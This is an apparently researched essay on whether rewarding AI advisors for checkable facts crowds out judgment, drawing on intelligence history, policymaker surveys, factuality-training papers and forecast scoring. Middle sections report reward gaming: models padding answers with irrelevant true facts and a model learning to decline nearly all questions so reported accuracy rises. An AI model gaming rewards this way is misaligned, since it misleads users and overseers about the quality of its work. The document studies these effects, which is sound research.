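More facts may not solve this. Kent wrote in 1964 that, within limits, collecting more facts made it easier to estimate how an opponent would behave. The War on the Rocks commentary *When the world's at stake* argues that beyond some point extra information confuses more than it helps. It cites a September 1962 estimate in which Kent's office called it "highly unlikely" that the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. American aircraft photographed the missiles there the following month. This one failure cannot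 establish that the analysts had too much information, and they may well have had too little. But it does show that careful analysts with a lot of evidence can still misjudge what another government will do.

### What officials say they want from advisors

David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, recounts in Policy Options (2014) that Kent thought judgments about future conditions mattered most to decision-makers. Willmoore Kendall disagreed in a 1949 review of Kent's book on strategic intelligence. According to the CIA's *Kent Kendall Debate 1949*, Kendall wanted intelligence to help political leaders achieve their goals, largely by identifying which parts of a problem the United States could influence. He was therefore asking for causal claims more than forecasts.

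Later critics of the CIA mostly sided with Kendall. Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002) reviews five reports from the 1990s. In one, a 1996 task force found that policymakers outside the Defense Department too often considered intelligence analysis unreliable, unhelpful or irrelevant. In another, a working group on intelligence reform concluded that the purpose of analysis is to help the policymaker shape the future rather than to predict it. An earlier publication from the same organization listed what such analysis should identify, including the factors the United States could influence and the likely results of particular American actions. In the terms used for the wage-subsidy memo, these are causal claims and conditional forecasts.

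Doug MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, compared the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to assess the opponent so that the coach can plan the game, not to predict the final score. The officials whose complaints Davis collected in his paper on tensions with policymakers similarly wanted to know about foreign leaders' strengths, weaknesses and motives, and where pressure might work. They scorned analysts' "opinions". Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, argued that a single confident conclusion becomes a weapon for one side in a policy dispute, while a set of alternative interpretations is useful to everyone.

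These accounts come from people with a stake in the argument. Davis belonged to the working group whose conclusion he quotes, and he notes that politics often influenced officials' criticisms. An official who dislikes an estimate has a reason to ask for more alternatives. Even so, the officials wanted help with causes and consequences as well as facts, and many preferred to draw the final conclusion themselves.

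Surveys reach more people, but their questions fit the problem less well. Paul Avey and Michael Desch sent a survey to 915 current and former senior US national security officials, and 234 completed it. The officials rated how useful different social science research methods were to policymakers. *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch 2013) gives the full results.

| Type of research | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
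|---|---|---|
| Area studies | 66% | 31% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 37% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 42% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 40% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 53% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 50% |
| Formal models | 4% | 36% |

In a later summary, *Policymakers follow pertinent academic research, but see much of it as irrelevant* (2014), Avey and Desch stress officials' aversion to quantitative work, except in economics and opinion polling. In the table, however, 71% of respondents found quantitative analysis at least somewhat useful, and formal models were the only type of work that a majority rated as not useful.

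The survey asked about research methods and did not separate types of claim. A book on the tribes of Pakistan may contain facts, explanations and forecasts, but the officials rated the whole genre. Their written comments are more specific but do not support a single conclusion. One official said that analysis of underlying causes, rather than current symptoms, had deep policy value. Another dismissed a book as "heavy on opinion, light on evidence" and added that government already had enough opinion. A third considered anything that tried to predict the behaviour of governments in the aggregate useless. Another official said the same of any research paper longer than 10 to 15 pages, so filler can make a paper less useful, whereas the minister's calculation counts it as zero.

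The survey also suggests that the calculation for a single decision misses part of what advice does. When asked how the arguments of social science research related to their work, only 13% of respondents said the arguments applied directly, while 69% said they provided intellectual background and 19% said they provided a common language. If officials use an AI system's advice in the same way, much of its value will appear in decisions made months later, and nobody will be able to trace it to one sentence in a memo.

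*Measuring what policymakers want from academics*, a Good Authority commentary on the survey, notes that the respondents were fairly senior and overwhelmingly from the Defense Department, while officials across government, often junior ones, use scholarship. It still calls the survey the best systematic measure available of what policymakers want from this field.

*TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), which also covered trade and development officials, found that 89% of respondents wanted university scholars to create new information or knowledge for policymakers, compared with 72% in the 2011 survey, and 76% wanted them as informal advisors, compared with 87%. These differences are weak evidence of a move away from advice and towards facts, because the two surveys drew on different groups of officials, only about 8% of those contacted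 in 2022 responded, and "new knowledge" could include a new causal finding.

In New Zealand, the economics consultancy NZIER has graded samples of government agencies' written advice for fitness for purpose for more than 25 years. Yeabsley (2025), in *Building a Working Relationship*, writes that bringing ministers to an informed decision takes more than "piling up facts and analysis". The reviewers now use a government framework with four parts: context, analysis, advice and action. Evidence is mentioned under analysis, but papers are also expected to engage the decision-maker and identify who will do what next. Experienced policy advisors assign the grades, so the grades reflect what the profession values. They do not separate the contribution of facts from that of judgments.

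### What one minister asked ChatGPT

Officials may ask for different things in practice than they report in surveys. In March 2025 the British government released prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had entered into ChatGPT in his official capacity. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven prompts with their answers. In four of them, Kyle asked for definitions or simple explanations, twice of "digital inclusion" and once each of antimatter and quantum physics. In the other three, he asked which podcasts he should appear on, which of those had the most listeners, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

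Kyle therefore asked for one recommendation, one causal explanation and no forecasts. The causal question bears most directly on policy. ChatGPT listed ten reasons, including cost, skills shortages and resistance to change, and suggested remedies he had not asked for, such as grants and training programmes. As with the memo's causal claims, a checker could confirm the skills shortage more easily than its effect. The answer did not rank the ten reasons, although a minister choosing between training and grants would need to know which obstacle was larger.

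Seven prompts from one person cannot show what officials in general ask. They also exclude any prompts unrelated to official business, which the department does not release. In reply to a later request, the department said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. A government spokesperson said in The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* that Kyle's use of the tool did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials. So Kyle may have taken his harder questions to his staff.

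Other uses involve few claims of any kind. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes a chatbot that Singapore's government offers its officials for writing emails, doing research and generating ideas. Many requests to such a tool would suit neither a fact-check nor a judgment score, so a developer would have to select the advisory ones before estimating how much of the tool's value as an advisor lies in judgment.

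### An experiment that removes claims

None of these surveys, reviews or records measures how much each kind of claim improves decisions. A controlled experiment could measure this by removing one kind at a time from real memos. The researchers would need memos about past decisions whose results are now fairly well known, such as decisions about job schemes that were later tested in randomized trials. They would also need officials who had not worked on those decisions and did not know how they had turned out.

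Two coders would split each memo into claims and label each claim using the four questions about where an answer could come from. An editor would then prepare several versions of each memo, and the researchers would randomly assign these versions to the officials.

| Version of the memo | What a comparison with the full memo measures |
|---|---|
| No causal claims | The loss from removing explanations |
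| No forecasts | The loss from removing predictions |
| No interpretations | The loss from removing readings of motive or meaning |
| No recommendations | The loss from removing explicit advice |
| No checkable facts | The loss from leaving judgments without visible support |
| Random claims cut to the same length | The effect of having less to read |
| No memo, only the question | The value of the whole memo |

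Each official would read several memos on different subjects, see only one version of each, and choose from a fixed list of options. The researchers would set the value of every option in advance, so that they could not adjust it after seeing the choices. Counting changed decisions would not be enough, because a persuasive but wrong forecast also changes decisions.

To score the memos with the minister's payoffs, suppose half of the schemes in the study created jobs. With the full memos, officials extend 80% of the successful schemes and 20% of the failures, for an average payoff of 34 million per decision (0.40 × 100 − 0.10 × 60). Without the causal claims, they extend 90% of both, and the average falls to 18 million (0.45 × 100 − 0.45 × 60). The causal claims would therefore be worth 16 million per decision. If removing the number of participating firms from the memos changed no decisions,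 that number would be worth nothing to these officials.

A recommendation often implies a causal claim. An official who reads "extend the scheme" can guess that the advisor thinks it works even if the editor has deleted the explanation, so the researchers would need some versions with both the recommendation and the explanation removed. They would also need many memos, because testing many officials on the same three would mainly show the effects of those three. Programmes with randomized trials are also easier to evaluate than most of what ministers decide, so the results might not apply to a diplomatic crisis.

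The share of an advisor's value that lies in judgment would probably also vary with the reader. An official with twenty years in employment policy may reach the advisor's conclusion from the unemployment figures alone, so deleting the judgment would take little away from the advice. A newly appointed minister may be unable to do so. The researchers should therefore recruit both kinds of reader and report the losses separately, and a developer should use the results for the kind of reader who will receive the advice.

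## Whether rewarding checkable facts displaces judgment

The editing experiment would measure how much worse decisions become when someone deletes an advisor's judgments. Training with a factuality reward might cause a similar loss if it teaches the advisor to write fewer judgments. Training could leave the six unscored judgments in the wage-subsidy memo unchanged, replace them with facts, or change their wording. Economists have studied a similar problem in jobs where employers can measure only part of the work.

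### Paying for the measured task

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus for the measured task can draw effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

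A simplified version has two tasks. The worker puts effort *t*₁ into the measured task and *t*₂ into the unmeasured one, at a personal cost *C* that depends on both, and earns a bonus *α* for each unit of *t*₁. Let *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ be the rates at which each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and let *C*₁₂ be the rate at which doing more of one makes the other harder. When the worker chooses the best mix, effort on the unmeasured task responds to the bonus as follows:

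d*t*₂/d*α* = −*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²)

The denominator is positive whenever the worker has a single best mix, so the direction of the effect depends on the sign of *C*₁₂. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete and a larger bonus reduces unmeasured effort. If it is negative, the tasks help each other and a larger bonus increases both measured and unmeasured effort.

Suppose a human advisor with no bonus would spend five hours checking figures and five hours on judgment. The advisor's cost of effort is quadratic around that point, with *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ equal to 1, and the employer pays a bonus of 3 per hour of checking. Checking rises to nine hours whether *C*₁₂ is 0.5 or −0.5, but judgment falls to three hours in the first case and rises to seven in the second.

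The loss therefore requires that the tasks compete for the worker's effort and that the worker would do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, since otherwise there would be no unmeasured work to lose. If the employer values that work, the best bonus for the measured task is smaller than it would be if that were the worker's only task. It can be zero, which is one explanation for why many jobs pay a fixed wage.

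Rewarding a language model for checkable facts can displace judgments even though the model does not tire or value its time. Developers cap the length of training answers, so a paragraph of extra facts can leave less room for a forecast. The scoring rule may also penalize judgments that are passed to the verifier. Finally, a typical GRPO update applies the same advantage to every word of an answer, so if the high-scoring answers in a group happen to contain fewer judgments, training makes judgments rarer even though nobody scored them.

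Other forces work against this displacement. The penalty for drifting from the reference model helps preserve its earlier behavior, including giving advice. An advisor that gets the current unemployment rate right also has a better basis for forecasting the next one. The economic theory is a guide to what to look for, but the outcome depends on the details of the reward.

### What Meta's reward pays for

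*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by a team from Meta and the University of Washington, gives a reward with three parts. Let *F* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the total number that the extractor passes to the verifier. The reward is

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third, *W* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer better than one from the model before this training, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format receives −1 regardless of its content.

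The table applies the first term to the wage-subsidy memo.

| Version of the invented memo | *F* | *T* | *F*/(*T* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written, with all six judgments discarded by the extractor | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| One more discarded judgment, or one fewer | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| One judgment extracted and found unsupported | 3 | 5 | 0.50 |
| A true fact in place of that judgment | 4 | 5 | 0.67 |
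| The same judgment credited to a named body that did make it | 4 | 5 | 0.67 |

With a strict extractor, this term gives the advisor no direct reason to keep or drop a judgment, but with a looser one it gives a reason to drop some. If the advisor adds a claim that will reach the verifier and has probability *p* of finding support, the expected value of the first term becomes (*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2), which is higher than before only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*T* + 1). For the memo, this threshold is 0.60. A causal claim with a one-in-four chance of finding support would therefore lower the expected score, even if it were correct and the minister needed it. The threshold also rises as the first term does. Once that term reaches 0.90, adding a claim with an 85% chance of support would lower its expected value.

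Even with *λ* at zero, the first term rewards extra facts. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.50, while an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91. The Meta team's main model uses *λ* = 0 and *μ* = 0.1, so winning the relevance comparison adds 0.10. Adding two filler claims to the original memo would raise its first term from 0.60 to 0.71, which is slightly more than the advisor would lose if the padding kept the memo from winning the comparison.

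The relevance term could still protect judgments if the judge rates a memo more highly for answering the minister's question. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small 8-billion-parameter model that the team started training from. It wrote its own answer to each prompt and then assessed whether the answer from the model being trained was better.

### Results from training on it

The team generated 7,000 training questions. It first sampled ten answers to each of about 3,000 of them and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest factual precision. It then trained the model on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, using different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which another model, GPT-4o, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

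| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
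| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers more accurate but lowered their win rate in GPT-4o's comparisons. Adding a small reward for detail increased precision further, although longer answers normally contain more mistakes. The model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding a relevance term to the reward brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. A larger reward for detail pushed the win rate below 50% again, even with the relevance term.

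In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

In the table, rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, even though such a reward can favour short answers. The 1 added to the denominator may partly explain this, because it gives very short answers low scores. The team also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. They chose pairs in which the more precise answer was about as long as the other, but the win rate still fell, to 37.8%, so answers can lose appeal without becoming short.

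A win rate is a crude measure of how judgment changed. GPT-4o may have marked answers down for irrelevant facts or for lacking an explanation that the original model would have given, or it may have been influenced by their style. No human graded the answers, and the team gave cost as the reason.

### An independent reproduction

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods, including Meta's. They first followed each method's original setup as closely as they could, then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on biographies, fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions.

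None of the five methods substantially improved on the original model on this common benchmark. Meta's method produced one small, statistically significant gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, but the gain was not significant when they used a different value of *K*. Another method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims.

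For every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler claims. In a first run of Meta's method without the relevance term, some answers repeated the Leon Wildes pattern. When asked for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer's precision term was 0.93. When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple in China, and the answer scored 0.84. Across the biographies, the reward rose with the number of filler claims.

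These cases show that the reward gives credit for filler, but they don't show that training created it, because the original model wrote filler too. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the original model's precision by about 7 points on biographies and 13 on fact-seeking instructions, compared with 4 and 15 points for the model trained with Meta's full reward. The filter was also too strict. When two authors labelled a sample of 300 claims by hand, they agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed.

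The reproduction is weak evidence of what Meta's method does at full strength. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The average reward barely changed during the run. When they tested this first run in a setup close to Meta's, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original results. A model that has barely learned to earn the reward probably would not show the reward's side effects either. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary from run to run.

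Two of the other methods changed the form of the answers much more. FAITH's average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The drop came before reinforcement learning began, so it was mostly due to the training examples, which were short answers to quiz questions.

KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, an attempt scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average, which is better than declining only when *p* is above two thirds. In several runs, the model learned to decline almost every question. A run that followed the published procedure did not do this, but the model that KnowRL's developers released declined 93% of 500 short questions, up from 10% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure leaves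 out declined questions.

An advisor trained on such a reward would have a reason not to predict how the opposition will vote, since few political forecasts are two-thirds certain. Its advice would then leave out the forecast without adding any filler claims.

### Verifiers and reward models on open-ended tasks

Rewarding a model for checkable facts is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The usual alternative for open-ended requests is a reward model, a separate network that is trained on human preferences and scores a whole response without a reference answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Each run used the same training algorithm, 5,000 prompts and the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no chat training.

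The table shows each trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which tests models on open-ended requests and adjusts for answer length. The starting model had a win rate of 4.3%.

| Training prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields, with reference answers | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Open-ended chat | Not run, as there is no reference answer | 61.2% |

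Training with a verifier improved open-ended answers a great deal, though much less than training with a reward model on chat prompts. The measured and unmeasured tasks therefore seem to have helped each other. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the three models it assessed in the same order. The starting model may partly explain the improvement, because a raw model that has never learned to converse can gain from almost any training that teaches it to answer questions. A finished assistant already has that ability, so a developer who applies a factuality reward to one risks losing more.

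One of the experiments comes closer to that situation. Yin and colleagues took the model trained on chat with a reward model and trained it further with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2% when the further training used mathematics prompts, but only to 60.4% when it used questions from many fields. Scores on a second open-ended benchmark, Arena-Hard, barely changed in either case. The loss therefore depended on both the prompts and the benchmark. The verifiers checked only final answers, so they could not have penalized an unsupported sentence in the middle of a response, as a claim-by-claim reward can.

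Verifiable rewards may also affect how a model handles uncertainty. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had more reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%), but its accuracy on the additional questions was modest. The reward cannot be the only cause of the drop in unanswered questions, because in a smaller family of models the number also fell, from 1,136 to 102, after imitation training on worked reasoning. A model in that family trained with reinforcement learning left 103 unanswered.

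KnowRL's model learned to decline questions, while R1 attempted more of them, so we can't say in general whether training will make a model decline more or less often. "The evidence does not settle this" can be the most useful sentence in a memo to a minister, and developers who look only at accuracy will not notice if a model stops writing it.

### Insight and accuracy in finished systems

*MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) compared 13 "deep research" systems already in use, which search the web and write long reports. On 70 text-only tasks, a language model graded each report for qualities such as coverage and insight, and an automated checker labelled its factual statements right, wrong or unknown. The tasks are closer to policy advice than biographies are, because many require a decision, a comparison or an analysis of regulation.

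The results for all 13 systems do not suggest a trade-off between insight and factuality. The overall quality of the reports had a weak positive correlation with their factuality, and MiroThinker-H1, which was made by the team that wrote the benchmark, scored well on both insight (80.3 out of 100) and factuality (81.1). Two systems do suggest a trade-off when taken alone. Kimi-K2.5 Deep Research had the second-highest insight score, 79.8, but one of the lowest factuality scores, 65.4. Manus-1.6-Max Wide Research had the lowest insight score, 54.8, but a higher factuality score than Kimi-K2.5, 72.6.

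The checker's scoring may also widen the gap between Kimi and Manus, because an unknown statement lowers the factuality score as much as a wrong one. When the statements from all the reports are pooled, 66.7% of Kimi's were right, against 75.2% of Manus's. Leaving out the unknown statements raises these figures to 86.2% and 91.2% and shrinks the gap from 8.5 points to 5. A report with more interpretation could contain more statements that the checker cannot settle, but Kimi also made more errors.

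The comparison is also correlational. The systems differ in their underlying models, search tools, instructions and training, and MiroEval did not test whether a factuality reward caused any of the differences in their results.

### Signs of change in the unchecked text

None of these experiments included a count of judgments before and after training. A few of their figures are indirect clues, because they show how much text surrounded the checkable claims.

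In the first stage of Meta's method, the model imitates the most precise of ten answers. Amatya and colleagues report that on fact-seeking instructions, this stage cut the average answer from 21.9 sentences to 14.8 and from 29.2 verifiable claims to 25.5. The answers lost about a third of their sentences but only an eighth of their claims, so claims per sentence rose from 1.3 to 1.7. On biographies, the ratio stayed at 2.0.

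Most of the sentences missing from the answers to fact-seeking instructions therefore contained few or no checkable claims. They may have contained judgments, but they may also have been introductions, closing offers of help or unneeded advice. The examples that the Meta team wrote by hand to generate the training answers could also have made the style more compact.

Answers changed in a similar way when the researchers trained a small model with a method called FactAlign. Average answer length fell from 705 to 593 words, while the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. The share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times also fell, from 33% to 19%, so some of the lost text was repetition.

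*Learning to Reason for Factuality* includes an example in which training added interpretation instead of displacing it. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model gave a long list of names, dates and statistics, many of them invented. The trained model left out most of these inventions and added vague interpretations. For instance, it wrote that the hospital's response to COVID-19 was important, "highlighting its ongoing relevance in contemporary healthcare". A strict extractor would discard a remark like this, so the model would not be penalized for it. The reward could therefore leave an advisor making as many judgments as before, but with less content in them.

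Some training methods could remove judgments more directly. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) built training answers by deleting statements until the rest met a chosen level of accuracy. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false and deleted those with the lowest probability of "true" first. In the wage-subsidy memo, this method would probably delete the interpretation of the finance ministry's silence before the number of participating firms. Gong and colleagues tested it only on biographies, which contain few judgments.

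Rewards built on checkable answers can therefore push a model towards filler, brevity or a particular format, but most of the evidence comes from fact-seeking prompts. The Meta team's published examples of training questions include how barriers keep salt water out of aquifers and how credit card interest works. Some of the examples ask about causes, but only ones that are settled textbook material. Answers to policy questions might suffer more, because judgments make up more of a good answer, or less, because even a weak judge would detect that a memo had no recommendation.

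### A test for displacement

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same policy questions with different rewards, then count the judgments in their answers to new questions. The starting model should already write useful advice. Every copy should get the same number of training steps, limit on answer length and penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Reward used in training | What it would reveal |
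|---|---|
| None | How many judgments the model writes to begin with |
| Factuality, with judgments discarded by the extractor | Whether rewarded facts crowd out unscored judgments |
| Factuality, with judgments sent to the verifier | Whether penalties for unsupported claims remove more |
| The same factuality scores, shuffled among the answers to each question | How much the model changes when the score carries no information |
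| A reward model trained on human preferences | Whether ordinary preference training has the same effect |

The shuffled scores are the main control. They have the same spread as the real scores, so the updates are of similar size, but they do not favour any type of answer. Without this control, researchers could mistake random drift for displacement. Comparison with training on a reward model, the usual alternative, then shows whether a loss is specific to rewarding factuality or occurs with both methods.

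Two coders would label the claims as in the editing experiment, reading the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. They could not rely on VeriScore or a similar extractor, because it discards the claims they need to count. They should record whether the advisor makes each judgment in its own voice or attributes it to someone else, since the reward favors attribution. They should also note whether each judgment is specific enough to affect the decision, to catch empty remarks like the one in the Bellevue answer.

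The researchers would report judgments per answer and per 100 words. Suppose the starting model writes six judgments in 400 words, or 1.5 per 100 words. After training on shuffled scores, the control, it writes 5.4 in 360 words, still 1.5 per 100. After training on the factuality reward, it writes 3.5 in 350 words, or 1.0 per 100. The factuality reward would then have removed 1.9 more judgments per answer than the control training did, and shorter answers would explain little of that difference.

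The number of test questions needed depends on how much the difference between two models varies from question to question. If the difference in the number of judgments they make has a standard deviation of 4, the researchers need about 500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a judgment. They should also repeat each training run with several random starting points, because the number of judgments could rise or fall by chance in a single run.

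A finding of no displacement would be weak evidence unless factual precision had clearly improved. The reproduction had this weakness, because its model had barely learned to earn the reward. Tu and colleagues recommend further controls for this kind of training that would also suit the test: giving each model the same number of attempts at a question, tracking how often models decline to answer, and, where a language model is the judge, checking whether small changes to its instructions alter the verdicts.

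Counting judgments would still not show whether the remaining ones were good. An advisor who dropped three careless forecasts and kept a sound one could give better advice than before. The researchers should therefore give officials a sample of the answers and score the officials' decisions, as in the editing experiment.

### Rewarding only fact-seeking questions

One way to avoid displacement is to apply the factuality reward only to instructions that call for facts. FLAME, another of the five methods in the reproduction, does this. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, a classifier first labels each instruction as fact-based or not. For fact-based instructions, training favours the answers with the highest factual precision. For the rest, such as a request for a poem, it favours the answers that score best on a separate reward for following instructions.

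FLAME's developers reported that this made the model more factual without making it less helpful. The reproduction, with a 70-billion-parameter model, also found a gain in factuality, but the model became less helpful. FLAME beat the standard training pipeline on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original results. On general requests, a judge model preferred FLAME's answers to the standard pipeline's in only 37.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.2% in the original. The original reward models had never been released and the original judge was no longer available, so the researchers used substitutes and could not say how much of the drop these caused.

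Classifying the prompts is also difficult. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that the Meta team used a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from a large collection of real chats. The results were unreliable and included many poor prompts, so the team generated its own questions instead.

Even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem for policy advice. When the minister asks whether to extend the wage subsidy, a good answer needs the cost of the scheme, an explanation of its effect, a forecast and a recommendation. If the classifier labels the question fact-based, training favours the memo with the highest factual precision, even if its advice is poor. Under any other label, the false claim about the neighbouring country goes unchecked and may mislead the minister. Splitting the request into several prompts would help only a little, because the recommendation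 has to draw on the facts. The designer has to separate the claims inside each answer, sending the four checkable ones to the fact-checker and scoring the six judgments in other ways.

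## Scoring forecasts before and after the outcome is known

The wage-subsidy memo forecasts that the opposition will back the bill this session and that, without an extension, youth unemployment will pass 14% by December. Forecasts are the only judgments for which events can later supply a reference answer, so a designer can score them if the advisor writes them precisely and someone keeps the record until the outcome is known.

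### From a sentence to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Rewrite the forecast as an event that will clearly happen or not happen by a given date, and attach a probability.
2. Record it, along with the date on which the advisor made it.
3. Resolve it after the deadline, using a source named in advance.
4. Score the probability against the outcome.

The forecast about the opposition might become "There is a 70% chance that at least half of the opposition's members will vote for the bill at its final reading before the session ends, according to the official record". The designer also has to decide what happens if parliament never holds the vote. If that counts as a "no", the advisor's probability must include the chance that the bill never reaches a vote. If the forecast is discarded instead, the probability is conditional on a vote taking place. Either rule can work, but the advisor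 needs to know which one applies before choosing a number.

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that the opposition will back the bill scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose the advisor believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*. The expected score is

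*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The advisor's report affects only the last term, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. The table shows this for an advisor who believes the probability is 70%, and compares the Brier score with a score that does not square the error.

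| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected error without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the error were not squared, the advisor would score best by claiming certainty, so a developer who trained a model on that score would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

One score reveals little about an advisor, because sound 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. Averages over many forecasts are more informative, but researchers calculate them differently. Some add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, and some reverse the sign so that higher is better. Scores from different studies are often not comparable because of these differences and because some questions are harder than others.

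### Forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports

The closest human equivalent to scoring a policy advisor is a Canadian study. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials. In internal drafts, they gave forecasts a number on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, and they removed the numbers from the finished reports. Mandel writes in *Policy Options* that the numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean.

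The analysts sorted their own judgments into three types, and their managers made the final decision. Of 3,881 judgments, 59.7% were unconditional forecasts, 15.0% were conditional forecasts and 25.3% were explanations, such as the probable cause of an event. The scheme had no category for recommendations because the secretariat does not recommend policies. Only the unconditional forecasts were given numerical probabilities, and some of those forecasts could not be scored.

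| Stage | Judgments remaining |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts left after removing team efforts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to translate. Two outside experts looked up what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded. For about 20% of the numerical forecasts the outcome was ambiguous, usually because the wording was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. 39% of the judgments received a score, even though the office employed specialists and kept careful records.

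The scored forecasts were very accurate, with a mean Brier score of 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split this into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016.

Someone who knew how often the events happened overall and gave that frequency as the probability every time would score 0.240. The analysts improved on this by 0.182 because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones (discrimination). They lost 0.016 because their stated probabilities did not fully match how often the events occurred (calibration). Most of this loss came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes worked out a correction that would, for example, change a stated 75% to 90%. It cut the average gap between probability and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, although they fitted and tested it on the same forecasts.

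Leaving out the vague cases could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous outcomes, counting them as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the score rose to 0.090. Treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% gave 0.097. Both are still good scores, but the check on ambiguous outcomes is lenient, because even a forecast made with complete certainty cannot score worse than 0.25 if the outcome counts as 0.5.

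### Why a survey of officials found the opposite

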